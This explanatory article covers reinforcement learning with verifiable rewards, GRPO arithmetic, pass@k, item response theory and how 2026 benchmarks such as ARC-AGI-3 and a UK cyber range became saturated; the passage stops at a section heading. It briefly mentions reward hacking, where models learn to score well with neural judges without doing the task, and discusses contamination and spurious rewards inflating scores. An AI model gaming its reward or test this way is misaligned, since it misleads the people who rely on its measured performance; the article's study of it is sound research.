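# Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and whether reasoning benchmarks can be kept hard enough

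## How training on checkable answers works, and why it uses up tests

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on problems whose answers a program can check. The model attempts a problem, a program marks the attempt right or wrong, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make attempts like the successful ones more likely. Developers use RLVR mainly for mathematics and programming, where a right answer is easy to recognise automatically. Most reasoning benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models, consist of the same kind of problem because automatic marking is cheap and leaves little room for dispute. RLVR therefore also raises models' scores on these benchmarks, and once the best models answer nearly every question correctly, researchers can no longer use the test to rank them.

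A language model is a program that takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or fragment of a word) that could come next. To produce an answer, software draws a token from those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats, often for thousands of tokens. The draws are random, so the same model can solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next. A complete attempt at a problem is called a rollout. Most of this subject depends on a model's success rate on a given problem, p, which lies between 0 and 1.

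A benchmark pairs each of its problems, or items, with an answer key: a reference answer, a required end state or a set of tests. The verifier is whatever applies the key, usually a program and sometimes another model. For a competition maths item, it may be a few lines of code that extract the final number from the model's text and compare it with the right one. For a programming item, it runs the model's code. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, built an early benchmark of this kind, HumanEval, from 164 hand-written problems with an average of 7.7 unit tests each. They preferred running tests to comparing the text with a reference solution because a correct program can look nothing like the reference.

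### One attempt or many

Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts does. A benchmark score averages either figure over all the items. The two scores can differ widely. Chen and colleagues found that Codex, an OpenAI model, solved 28.8% of HumanEval problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with a hundred. Its single-attempt success rates on three problems printed in the paper were 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. With ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^10, where p is the single-attempt rate. This is almost 1 for the easiest of the three, 0.84 for the middle one and 0.05 for the hardest.

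In practice nobody knows p exactly, and putting an estimate of it into that formula gives a biased result. Chen and colleagues instead draw n attempts, with n at least as large as k, count the c correct ones and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of k attempts that contain no success. Suppose a model makes 8 attempts and gets 2 right. Its pass@1 is 2/8, or 0.25. For pass@4, there are 70 ways to pick four attempts out of eight and 15 ways to pick four of the six failures, so the estimate is 1 − 15/70, about 0.79. The simpler formula with p = 0.25 would have given 0.68.

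Pass@1 measures how often a model's single attempt is correct, which is the accuracy a user gets when they can't check the reply. Pass@k assumes a judge who knows the right answer and picks the best of k attempts, so it is closer to a measure of what the model is able to solve. Most headline benchmark scores are pass@1.

### From o1 to DeepSeek-R1

Training by trial and numerical reward long predates language models. The version with checkable answers became widely known through OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (September 2024), which announced a model called o1. OpenAI applied large-scale reinforcement learning to the model's chain of thought, the working it writes out before answering. It reported that the model's single-attempt accuracy (pass@1) on AIME, a hard American high-school maths exam, kept rising as the company used more computing power for training. It did not publish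 the algorithm. The announcement also included an early sign of the side effect, that tests get used up. OpenAI tested on AIME because recent models did so well on MATH and GSM8K, two older collections of maths problems, that scores on them no longer distinguished the models.

The name RLVR came two months later, from *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a family of openly released models. Earlier practice relied on a reward model, a second neural network that predicts which answers people will prefer. The Tülu developers replaced it with a verification function that gives a fixed reward for a correct answer and nothing otherwise. Of their 29,946 training prompts, half came from the training portions of GSM8K and MATH, and the other half were instructions with checkable constraints, in the style of the IFEval benchmark. The maths prompts included the same worked examples that the developers used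 when they ran the benchmarks, so training closely resembled the tests, although the test items were different. The 8-billion-parameter model improved from 84.3% to 87.6% on GSM8K. The 70-billion-parameter model stayed at 93.5%, which the developers thought was probably because the test left almost no room for improvement.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, described the training in detail. DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model, which had learned only to continue text, without first training the model on worked solutions. The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, improved its single-attempt accuracy (pass@1) on the 2024 AIME from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

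### One training step

The algorithm was Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek had introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). At each step, the training software had the current model attempt each of 32 questions 16 times, for a total of 512 attempts, or rollouts. A rollout could be up to 32,768 tokens long, and up to twice that late in R1-Zero's training.

The verifier then marks every rollout. For maths, it finds the final answer in an agreed place, such as a box, and compares it with the key. For programming, it compiles the code and runs it on test cases. DeepSeek also rewarded rollouts for keeping to the required layout, but the arithmetic below leaves that reward out, so each rollout earns 1 or 0. The company did not use neural networks to judge reasoning tasks because it had observed that models trained at large scale learn to score well with such judges without doing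 the task, which is known as reward hacking.

A mark alone is a poor guide to what should change. A 1 on a problem that the model always solves is no news, while a 1 on a problem that it almost always fails is worth a good deal. GRPO therefore compares each rollout with the others on the same problem. It subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards spread:

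advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The older standard algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), compares each answer's reward with an estimate of the expected reward, which comes from an additional network. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which saves a lot of computing. However, the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that practitioners often run GRPO with far more samples per prompt than other methods, because an answer's advantage depends entirely on how it compares with the others in its group.

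If 2 rollouts in a group of 8 are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is the square root of 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.433. Each correct rollout has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, or +1.73, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.25)/0.433, or −0.58. The software then adjusts the model's parameters to make the tokens of the two correct rollouts more likely, with weight 1.73, and those of the six wrong ones less likely, with weight 0.58. Every token in a rollout receives the same weight, so when sound working ends in a slip, all of it is treated as wrong. A clipping rule limits how far one update can shift the probabilities, and a penalty keeps the model close to a reference copy of itself. The R1-Zero run had 10,400 such steps, each with 32 questions.

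Now suppose all 8 rollouts are correct. Every reward equals the mean of 1, so every difference is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations usually add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. All 8 advantages are then exactly zero, and the model learns nothing from these rollouts, just as it would if all 8 had failed.

| Correct rollouts out of 8 | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong | Group standard deviation |
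|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 0 | – | 0 |

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proved that if k of G rollouts are correct, the GRPO update on that problem equals √(k(G − k))/G multiplied by a contrast between the average correct rollout and the average wrong one. The contrast gives the direction of the change, and the multiplier scales it. The multiplier is the group's standard deviation, which GRPO also divides by, and it is largest when the group splits evenly between correct and wrong answers. The proof covers 0/1 rewards and the first update on a fresh batch, and does not include the clipping rule or the penalty.

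### How the signal runs out

If the model solves a problem with probability p, the probability that a group of G rollouts all succeed or all fail is p^G + (1 − p)^G. Such a group produces no update. With 16 rollouts and p = 0.5, the probability is about 0.00003, so almost every group contains both successes and failures. It rises to 0.44 at p = 0.95 and 0.85 at p = 0.99, where roughly six groups in seven produce no update. Successful training raises p, so RLVR steadily moves its training problems toward the point where they are no longer useful.

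Bay and Yearick calculated how many groups would be unanimous on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 maths problems that records how often Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, solved each one in 64 attempts. For that model, 44% of groups would be unanimous at 8 rollouts and 32% at 16. Larger groups help only up to a point, since the model solved 7.2% of the problems every time and 4.0% never. Bay and Yearick also simulated 150 steps of training on 6,000 artificial problems with the same spread of difficulty, and the unanimous share climbed towards 100% as the simulated learner mastered them. The simulation gave each problem a single adjustable number and involved no language model, so it confirms the arithmetic but doesn't show how fast the share would rise with a real model.

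Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, measured this loss of useful training problems on a real model with only 1.5 billion parameters. The model attempted each of the 7,500 training problems in MATH 128 times. It solved 2,455 of them every time and another 2,147 at least 121 times, so more than 60% of the collection was nearly useless as ordinary training material, even for a model far from the frontier. Further training on those 2,147 problems raised its average over five maths benchmarks from 40.6% to 40.7%, while training on an equal number of problems that it solved about half the time raised it to 44.0%.

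That comparison probably overstates the effect a little. The half-solved problems came from a different and harder collection, so their content may account for some of the gain. Kim and colleagues also used Dr. GRPO, a variant without the division by the standard deviation, which gives easy problems even less weight. Bay and Yearick show that with large groups, the average size of the update is proportional to √(p(1 − p)) in GRPO and to p(1 − p) in Dr. GRPO. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.99, the GRPO update falls to a fifth of its peak and the Dr. GRPO update to a twenty-fifth. Easy problems also still provide some signal, though it is scarce. When Kim and colleagues started new attempts partway through the rare failed ones, the nearly exhausted problems became as useful as fresh ones.

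At the other extreme, a problem that the model never solves gives the algorithm no success to reinforce, which limits what the training can achieve. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) found that RLVR models beat their base models at pass@1, but the base models did better when both were allowed many attempts (pass@k with large k). On that evidence, the training mostly makes the model produce more often solutions that the base model could already find occasionally. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar average result across five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, with ordinary RLVR changing pass@256 by −0.5 percentage points. Individual results ranged from a gain of 24 points for one model on AIME 2025 to a loss of 18 for another on MATH500, a 500-problem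 test. A curriculum that included a few solutions from a teacher raised the average by 9.8 points, so the limit seems to apply to ordinary RLVR rather than to reinforcement learning in general.

This dispute matters less than one might expect for how long a benchmark stays useful. If training raises a model's success rate on an item from 30% to 99%, pass@1 on that item has almost no room left to improve, whether or not the base model could have solved it at least once in 256 tries.

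### The same quantity in a test

Designers of school examinations met the testing side of this problem decades before there were language models. The Rasch model, which Georg Rasch published in 1960, places the ability of test takers and the difficulty of items on one scale and predicts success from the difference:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 0.5. It rises to 0.73 when ability exceeds difficulty by one unit, and to 0.95 when it does so by three. Researchers now apply this model and its extensions to language models, treating each language model as an examinee and each benchmark item as an exam question. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) is a recent example.

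How much a single answer reveals about ability has a standard measure, Fisher information. For a right-or-wrong answer it is the square of the success curve's slope divided by the variance of the answer. The slope is the amount by which a small change in ability would alter the chance of success, and the variance is the amount of luck in the result. On the Rasch curve the slope at any point happens to be P(1 − P). The variance of a 0/1 outcome is also P(1 − P). Squaring one and dividing by the other leaves

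information = P(1 − P)

With p for the success rate, this is p(1 − p), the variance of the 0/1 reward in RLVR. Its square root, the standard deviation, sets the size of a GRPO step, while in Dr. GRPO the average update scales with the variance itself. The same quantity appears in training and testing because both depend on success changing with ability. When a model is nearly certain to solve a problem, a small change in ability hardly affects its success, so it learns little from the problem and its answers reveal little about the model.

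Information from independent items adds up, as *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) notes, so the loss has an exchange rate in items:

| Success rate p | Ability minus difficulty | Information p(1 − p) | Items needed to equal one item at p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.80 | 1.4 | 0.16 | 1.6 |
| 0.90 | 2.2 | 0.09 | 2.8 |
| 0.95 | 2.9 | 0.048 | 5.3 |
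| 0.99 | 4.6 | 0.0099 | 25 |

If two models are 0.7 apart on the ability scale, their expected scores on a hundred items whose difficulty matches the weaker model are 50 and 67. On a hundred items so easy that the weaker model scores 98, the stronger one should score 99. The same difference in ability produces a gap of seventeen items on the first test and one on the second, and luck alone can easily produce a gap of one. This is how benchmarks reach saturation, where the top models score close to the ceiling and their scores can't be distinguished statistically.

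More rollouts can recover some of the training signal, just as more items can recover some of a test's precision. In both cases the number needed rises steeply as p approaches 0 or 1, and at almost the same rate. Bay and Yearick calculate that when p is 0.5, a group needs 11 rollouts to deliver 95% of the update that a very large group would give. When p is 0.05 or 0.95, it needs 69.

When models of this family are fitted to real benchmarks, a few items provide most of the information. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) reports that on three tests of model safety, the vast majority of items gave almost no information about a model of median ability, while a small fraction supplied most of it. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) found that information collapsed most at the extremes of the ability range, which include the strongest models. Part of that collapse comes from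 treating each item's estimated difficulty as exact, and averaging over the uncertainty in the estimates largely avoids that part. The informative items also change as a model improves. In a simulated training run in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025), they were the ones whose difficulty was close to the model's ability at that point in training.

### Where the parallel stops

An item that is poor for training can still be useful in a test, because a test has to separate several models, while training concerns one at a time. Suppose an item lies three units above a weak model's ability and three units below a strong one's. The weak model solves it about 5% of the time and the strong one about 95%, so it is poor training material for both. Its Rasch information is also low at both ability levels, because that measures how well an item distinguishes a model from others of nearly the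 same ability. Yet the strong model will pass and the weak one fail about nine times in ten, so this single item will usually rank the two correctly. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) stresses that the same item can be highly informative at one ability level and quite ineffective at another.

A test for models of differing ability therefore needs items at every level of difficulty. An adaptive test, like the one in *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026), selects items separately for each model and skips those the model would almost certainly get right or wrong. This saves effort, but it can't provide informative items for the strongest model if the collection has none that are hard enough.

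A success rate of one half is also not enough to make an item good. If every model guesses on a yes-or-no question, p is 0.5 for all of them and the variance is at its maximum, but the answers don't depend on ability. The two-parameter version of the model accounts for this by giving each item a discrimination, a, which measures how sharply success rises with ability. The information becomes a²P(1 − P), which is zero for the guessing item because its a is zero.

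Even then the model assumes that a stronger system is more likely to solve every item. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* observes that language models differ systematically in which items favour them, and adds a term for the fit between each language model and each item. Where these differences are large, two language models with equal overall ability can have quite different success rates on the same problem, so a single difficulty figure describes neither of them well.

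A trainer can replace a problem once the model has mastered it, and some training algorithms do so automatically. A benchmark with a fixed list keeps all its items, and each stronger generation of models pushes more of them towards p = 1. Items that no current model can solve contribute as little to today's ranking as mastered ones, and a trainer would discard them too. In a benchmark, however, they leave room to measure future improvement, provided that their answer keys are right.

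## How fast scores have risen, and what the rise shows

The DeepSeek-R1-Zero training run raised the model's score on AIME 2024 from 15.6% to 77.9%, or from about 5 correct answers out of 30 to about 23. This is still the cleanest public measurement of how much RLVR can raise a test score. Since DeepSeek released the model in January 2025, models have made similar gains on much harder tests, some of them within months. These later gains are harder to interpret because developers changed the pretraining, the reinforcement learning and the amount of reasoning together, and testers sometimes changed the software around the model as well.

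### ARC-AGI-3, March to November 2026

The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that designs tests of general reasoning, released ARC-AGI-3 on 25 March 2026 (ARC Prize, *Blog*). The benchmark consists of turn-based games without instructions, in which the player has to explore and infer the goal (Henry, Wexler and colleagues, 2026, *ARC-AGI-3*). People can solve all of the games, but the best models scored under 1% at launch.

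The score measures efficiency as well as success. For each level, ARC Prize took the median number of actions among the people who completed it, and a model loses marks if it uses more. A perfect score is therefore well above the average human tester's, which OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates would be 48%.

Every score also depends on the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. ARC Prize's standard setup is the same for all companies and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes down. The adapted setup, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, uses the developer's own memory features. For OpenAI's models, it keeps the hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the history when it grows too long.

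| Date (2026) | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 March | Best models at launch | under 1% | – |
| 1 May | GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | – |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

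The GPT-5.5 score comes from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, the Opus 5 score from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, and both GPT-6 Astra scores from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives the standard scores for the last three models. For Fable 5.2, Zvi Mowshowitz had reported a slightly lower 79% in November. ARC Prize's *Results* gives the dates from July onward and Fable's 97.7%. It does not list the setup used for each score, but its figure for Gemini 4 Argon matches the adapted score, and Fable's is almost certainly an adapted score too.

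On the standard setup alone, the best score rose from under 1% to 81% in seven and a half months. A widely seen comparison showed a larger jump, from 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traced that comparison, which TNW had also printed, to a mix of the two setups. On the same setup, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7%, with eight weeks between the two models.

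Whether the test is saturated also depends on the setup. With the adapter, four models from three companies score between 97% and 100%, and Fable 5.2 trails GPT-6.2 Astra by two points. Without it, the same four score between 50% and 81%, and Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by eleven points.

### Other tests that models used up in 2026

Something similar happened in computer security. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that the model tries to break into. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a small and weakly defended network. The institute then built harder ranges with the National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time on Zero Energy, but on 1 December the AI Security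 Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both of those models had broken into it in every completed run.

*OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that experts spent five months building Zero Energy and expected it to last. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 runs out of 11 and GPT-6.2 Astra in 12 out of 12. These results can't show which model is better, and even 12 successes in 12 runs are compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true success rate as low as 78%. The conditions were also easier than in a real attack. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. Those conditions matter a great deal for judging the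 danger to real companies, but less for judging how long the test stayed hard. It went from unsolved to solved in every run between one generation of models and the next.

In mathematics, the comparable case is FrontierMath, a collection of very hard problems from the research group Epoch AI. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on the hardest tier as recently as early 2026, while GPT-5.5 reached about 75% and Claude Fable 5, released in June, reached 88%. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 98%. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has had access to many of its problems, so the rise in Anthropic's scores is better evidence of progress.

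Older tests have dropped out of use. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, combines several benchmarks into one index and keeps a separate list of legacy evaluations. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists 14 of these, including MATH-500, AIME 2025, the programming tests LiveCodeBench and SciCode, and two collections of expert questions, GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam. Several have successors in the current index. HLE-Diamond, a 1,000-question version, replaced Humanity's Last Exam, and Terminal-Bench 4.0 replaced Terminal-Bench 2.1. A tester can retire a benchmark because it costs too much or because its answers have leaked, so the list is weaker evidence of saturation than scores near 100%. It does show that a benchmark can be retired quickly, since the AIME 2025 problems date from February 2025 and were on the legacy list by the end of 2026.

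### Memory, tools and longer reasoning

Part of the rise came from changes outside the model. In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored badly on ARC-AGI-3, although it had helped settle open problems in mathematics. The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized older parts of the record instead of deleting them, the same model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it produced a sixth as much output.

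ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra at six levels of reasoning effort in both setups, so the effect of the harness can be compared with the effect of reasoning. On the standard setup, Astra's score rose from 17.5% at low effort to 62.7% at the maximum, although it scored 35.2% with reasoning switched off. With the adapter, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every level. Astra with reasoning off and the adapter's better memory therefore beat Astra at maximum effort on the standard setup by 34 points. However, scores this close to 100% leave little room for improvement, and more reasoning might help again on a harder set of games.

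ARC Prize and OpenAI disagreed about which score should count. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that ARC Prize wanted official scores to use one approach without any company's special settings, to keep comparisons fair. OpenAI answered that a test always measures the model together with its settings, and that testers should use the ones customers get. ARC Prize now publishes both scores. That seems right, because the score with a company's settings is closer to what a user would experience, while the standard score shows how well a model does with only its own notes. Measuring the pace of progress requires using the same kind of score throughout.

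Tools can affect scores as much as memory can. In *The Endless Exam*, Zhang (2026) gave models 69 problems that ask for a mathematical object, such as the largest possible graph obeying certain rules. A score of 100 means that a model's answers match the reference constructions on average. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 16.7 at medium effort, 34.9 at high effort, and 119.4 at high effort with code execution and web access. The last condition also removed the limit on output length, so the tools do not explain the whole gain. Some of the gain may also come from looking up answers. On the 30 problems with a published record, GPT-6 Astra with tools averaged 99.8% of the record and no model beat a record, as one would expect if it had found the published constructions online.

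More reasoning can lower a score. In Zhang's test, Claude Fable 5.1's score fell from 71.9 at medium effort to 43.7 at high effort because 32 of its 69 answers reached the output limit before they were complete.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that scored 75.6% on the public leaderboard of the ARC-AGI-3 contest. The agent runs on an open model compressed to fit one graphics card. It tests guesses about a game's rules in short bursts of actions and writes the confirmed and rejected ones to files it can reread. It does not train the model on the test games. One chosen entry switched after six hours to weights from additional reinforcement learning. Frieder credits the result to many design, inference and training choices together rather than any single one. The contest uses its own leaderboard and rules, so the 75.6% does not belong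 in the table above.

### What the leading laboratories disclose

None of this explains why GPT-6 Astra scored eight times as high as GPT-5.6 Sol in the same harness. That part of the rise must come from the models, or from prompting and effort settings that suit them better. In its announcement, OpenAI credits work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment together. The company was a little more specific about o1 in 2024, when it showed that accuracy rose with the computing power used for reinforcement learning. Outsiders have no equivalent of the R1-Zero measurement for a current frontier model, with scores before and after the RLVR stage in a fixed setup.

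Anthropic has likewise not explained how Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, where the previous record was 7.8%. ARC Prize attributed the lead to stronger logical reasoning. The Decoder raised the possibility that Anthropic could have trained the model on similar games without using the real ones, since Opus 5 was the first Anthropic model developed after the benchmark's format became public.

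Some evidence for that came from Witness, Guanghan Ning's private collection of interactive puzzles. Opus 5 scored 43.4 there, statistically tied with Fable 5 and Kimi K3, and its gain over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, was far smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. On a puzzle with common mechanics, it stated the hidden rules before making a move. On one that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning considered this typical of a model trained on data from the genre. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that one weak game could be an isolated lapse, and that Opus 4.8 also beat Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games despite scoring far lower overall. Ning later agreed that Opus 5 had improved on Witness overall, though by much less than on ARC-AGI-3.

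Both could be right. Training on a type of puzzle improves real skill at that type, and some of the skill carries over to similar types. But a benchmark that every laboratory targets will overstate progress on the wider ability it is supposed to represent.

### Whether RLVR extends what a model can do

Controlled evidence on RLVR's specific contribution comes mainly from small open models. Researchers agree that the training usually raises pass@1, but they disagree about what the evidence shows for problems that the base model cannot solve at all.

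The main evidence against the view that RLVR lets models solve problems their base models can't comes from *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025). Yue and colleagues found that base models usually overtake their RLVR-trained versions as k, the number of attempts allowed per problem, grows. On Minerva, a set of university-level science and maths questions, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at k = 128. Yue and colleagues also concluded that the training narrows the range of solutions a model tries.

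In data from Cai and colleagues, ordinary RLVR raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's pass@1 on MATH500, the share of problems solved in one attempt, from 9.2% to 12.4%. But it lowered pass@256, the share solved at least once in 256 attempts, from 73.6% to 55.4%, which means the trained model could solve a narrower range of problems. This narrowing is common but not universal. The same method raised Qwen3-8B's pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 12.2% to 36.7%.

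*ProRL* (2025), by Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia, argued that earlier studies had stopped training too soon and covered too few subjects. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. Pass@1 rose by 14.7 points in mathematics and 54.8 in logic puzzles. In some kinds of task, the trained model solved problems that the starting model failed to solve in any number of attempts. The range of problems the model could solve grew most where the starting model had been weak, and grew little or not at all on some of the mathematics it already handled well. This partly reconciles the two papers, because Yue and colleagues worked mostly with the mathematics and programming that base models see a lot of in pretraining.

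Cai and colleagues found that their five base models left 538 problems unsolved after 256 attempts, counting each model separately. After curriculum training, the models solved 226 of these, but the total unsolved fell only to 350 because they no longer solved about 38 problems that they had solved before. Each of the curriculum's three rounds included between 20 and 43 worked solutions from a teacher model. The result therefore shows that reinforcement learning can build on a few new ideas from outside. In this study, ordinary RLVR did not, on average, find such ideas alone.

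One of the five models, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, scored 0% on AIME 2024 at pass@1 in these tests and 16.7% at pass@256, though DeepSeek had reported 86% for it on the same exam. A difference that large suggests that the test conditions lowered the score, perhaps through a short limit on answer length. If so, some of the "newly solved" problems may be ones that the models could always solve but had now learned to finish within the limit.

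Pass@k results are themselves uncertain. A problem with no success in 256 attempts can still have a success rate of up to about 1.2%, at the 95% confidence level. If the true rate is 0.3%, the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts is 1 − 0.997^256, or 54%, so the problem will count as solved in about half of all runs even if the model doesn't change. A few problems switching between solved and unsolved therefore means little without repeated runs, which is why Cai and colleagues used three runs per problem when they sorted problems by difficulty.

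When k is large, a model can also succeed by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses have a 23% chance of including the right one. A base model guesses better than chance, so some of its successes after many attempts probably involve faulty reasoning. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) therefore counted an attempt as correct only if both the reasoning and the answer were right, and found that RLVR did improve correct reasoning. This weakens the case that base models can already do everything their trained versions can. The finding applies less to programming problems, where a guess seldom passes a good set of tests.

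Under ordinary RLVR, the benchmark items that models next learn to solve reliably are likely to be those the base model already solves a few times in a few hundred attempts. Items it never solves in that many attempts should stay hard for longer, until a better base model, a longer training run or a teacher's solutions bring them within reach.

### Rising scores without better reasoning

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) replaced the verifier with rewards that carried no useful information. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model from Alibaba, with correct rewards raised its accuracy on MATH-500 by 29.1 percentage points. Random rewards raised it by 21.4 points, and rewarding only wrong answers raised it by 24.1. Random rewards therefore produced nearly three quarters of the gain from correct ones, although they could not have taught the model which answers were right.

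Random rewards favour no answer over another on average, but training on them with GRPO strengthens whatever the model already tends to do. This happens because GRPO's clipping rule, which limits each update, treats likely and unlikely tokens differently. Before this training, Qwen2.5-Math reasoned by writing computer code, which it did not run, in about 65% of its answers, and those answers were right more often than the rest. Training raised the share to over 90%. The Llama and OLMo models, which lack this habit, gained little or nothing from the same training.

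*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) attributes the same gains to a more troubling cause, contamination, which is the presence of test problems in a model's training data. Given the first 60% of the text of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with under 4% for Llama-3.1-8B. The Qwen model could not complete any problem from a set that appeared after its release. Its pretraining data evidently included much of MATH-500. When Wu and colleagues instead trained the model on newly generated arithmetic problems, correct rewards improved its accuracy, but random and wrong rewards brought no steady gain.

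Both explanations can be true, since a training method that strengthens existing tendencies will also strengthen recall. Either way, much of the gain on MATH-500 in Qwen models reflects their pretraining, and much of the research on RLVR has tested Qwen models on MATH-500. In experiments by Cai and colleagues, ordinary RLVR raised pass@1 on MATH-500 by 6 to 26 points for the three Qwen models and by 3 points for Llama. The larger gains for Qwen are consistent with an effect of pretraining, but the models differ in too many other ways for this to be proof.

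The findings do not discredit RLVR in general. R1-Zero's base model solved only 15.6% of AIME 2024 before RLVR training, which raised the score by 62 points. No one has shown that random rewards can produce such a large gain from such a low start. But the exam had been online for most of a year before DeepSeek released the base model, so some of the problems may also have leaked into that model's training data.

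### Harder tests or cleaner ones

A benchmark needs harder items if models keep their gains on problems they cannot have seen, with the test setup unchanged. The standard-setup scores on ARC-AGI-3 largely meet this condition. ARC Prize does not publish the games behind its official scores, although the AI companies' own servers process them during testing. Zero Energy also meets the condition because it is a newly built network with no planted route that a model could have read about. On both benchmarks, replacing the items with new ones of equal difficulty would probably lower scores very little.

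MATH-500 has a different flaw, at least for the Qwen models, because its questions were online before the models were pretrained. New questions of the same difficulty would have exposed the false gains, but harder ones would not help if they also went online before the next round of pretraining. The easiest safeguard is the control that Shao and colleagues used, which is to train a model with random rewards. If these raise its score on a test nearly as much as correct rewards do, that score is not evidence for a training method. Errors in the answer key also need correcting, because a model that agrees with a wrong key has either made the same mistake or seen the key.

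Opus 5's results on ARC-AGI-3 and Witness lie in between. The model improved on both, but by very different amounts. Witness, a private test of the same ability, revealed the difference. Harder ARC-AGI-3 games in the familiar format would not have revealed it, because a company could train for those too.

When the harness accounts for the gain, as it did for GPT-5.6 Sol in July, replacing the problems doesn't address the cause. Testers should first run the old and new models in the same setup, then use only the remaining difference to judge how much harder the next test has to be.

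## Testing whether a benchmark still separates models

When every model runs in the same setup, differences in score come either from the models or from chance. A benchmark can still rank the best models only if their scores differ by more than chance would produce. People often judge this informally, calling a test used up once scores pass 90% or overtake the human average. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure of how used up a test is that anyone can calculate from a leaderboard, and applies it to 60 benchmarks.

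### Saturation, stagnation and mastery

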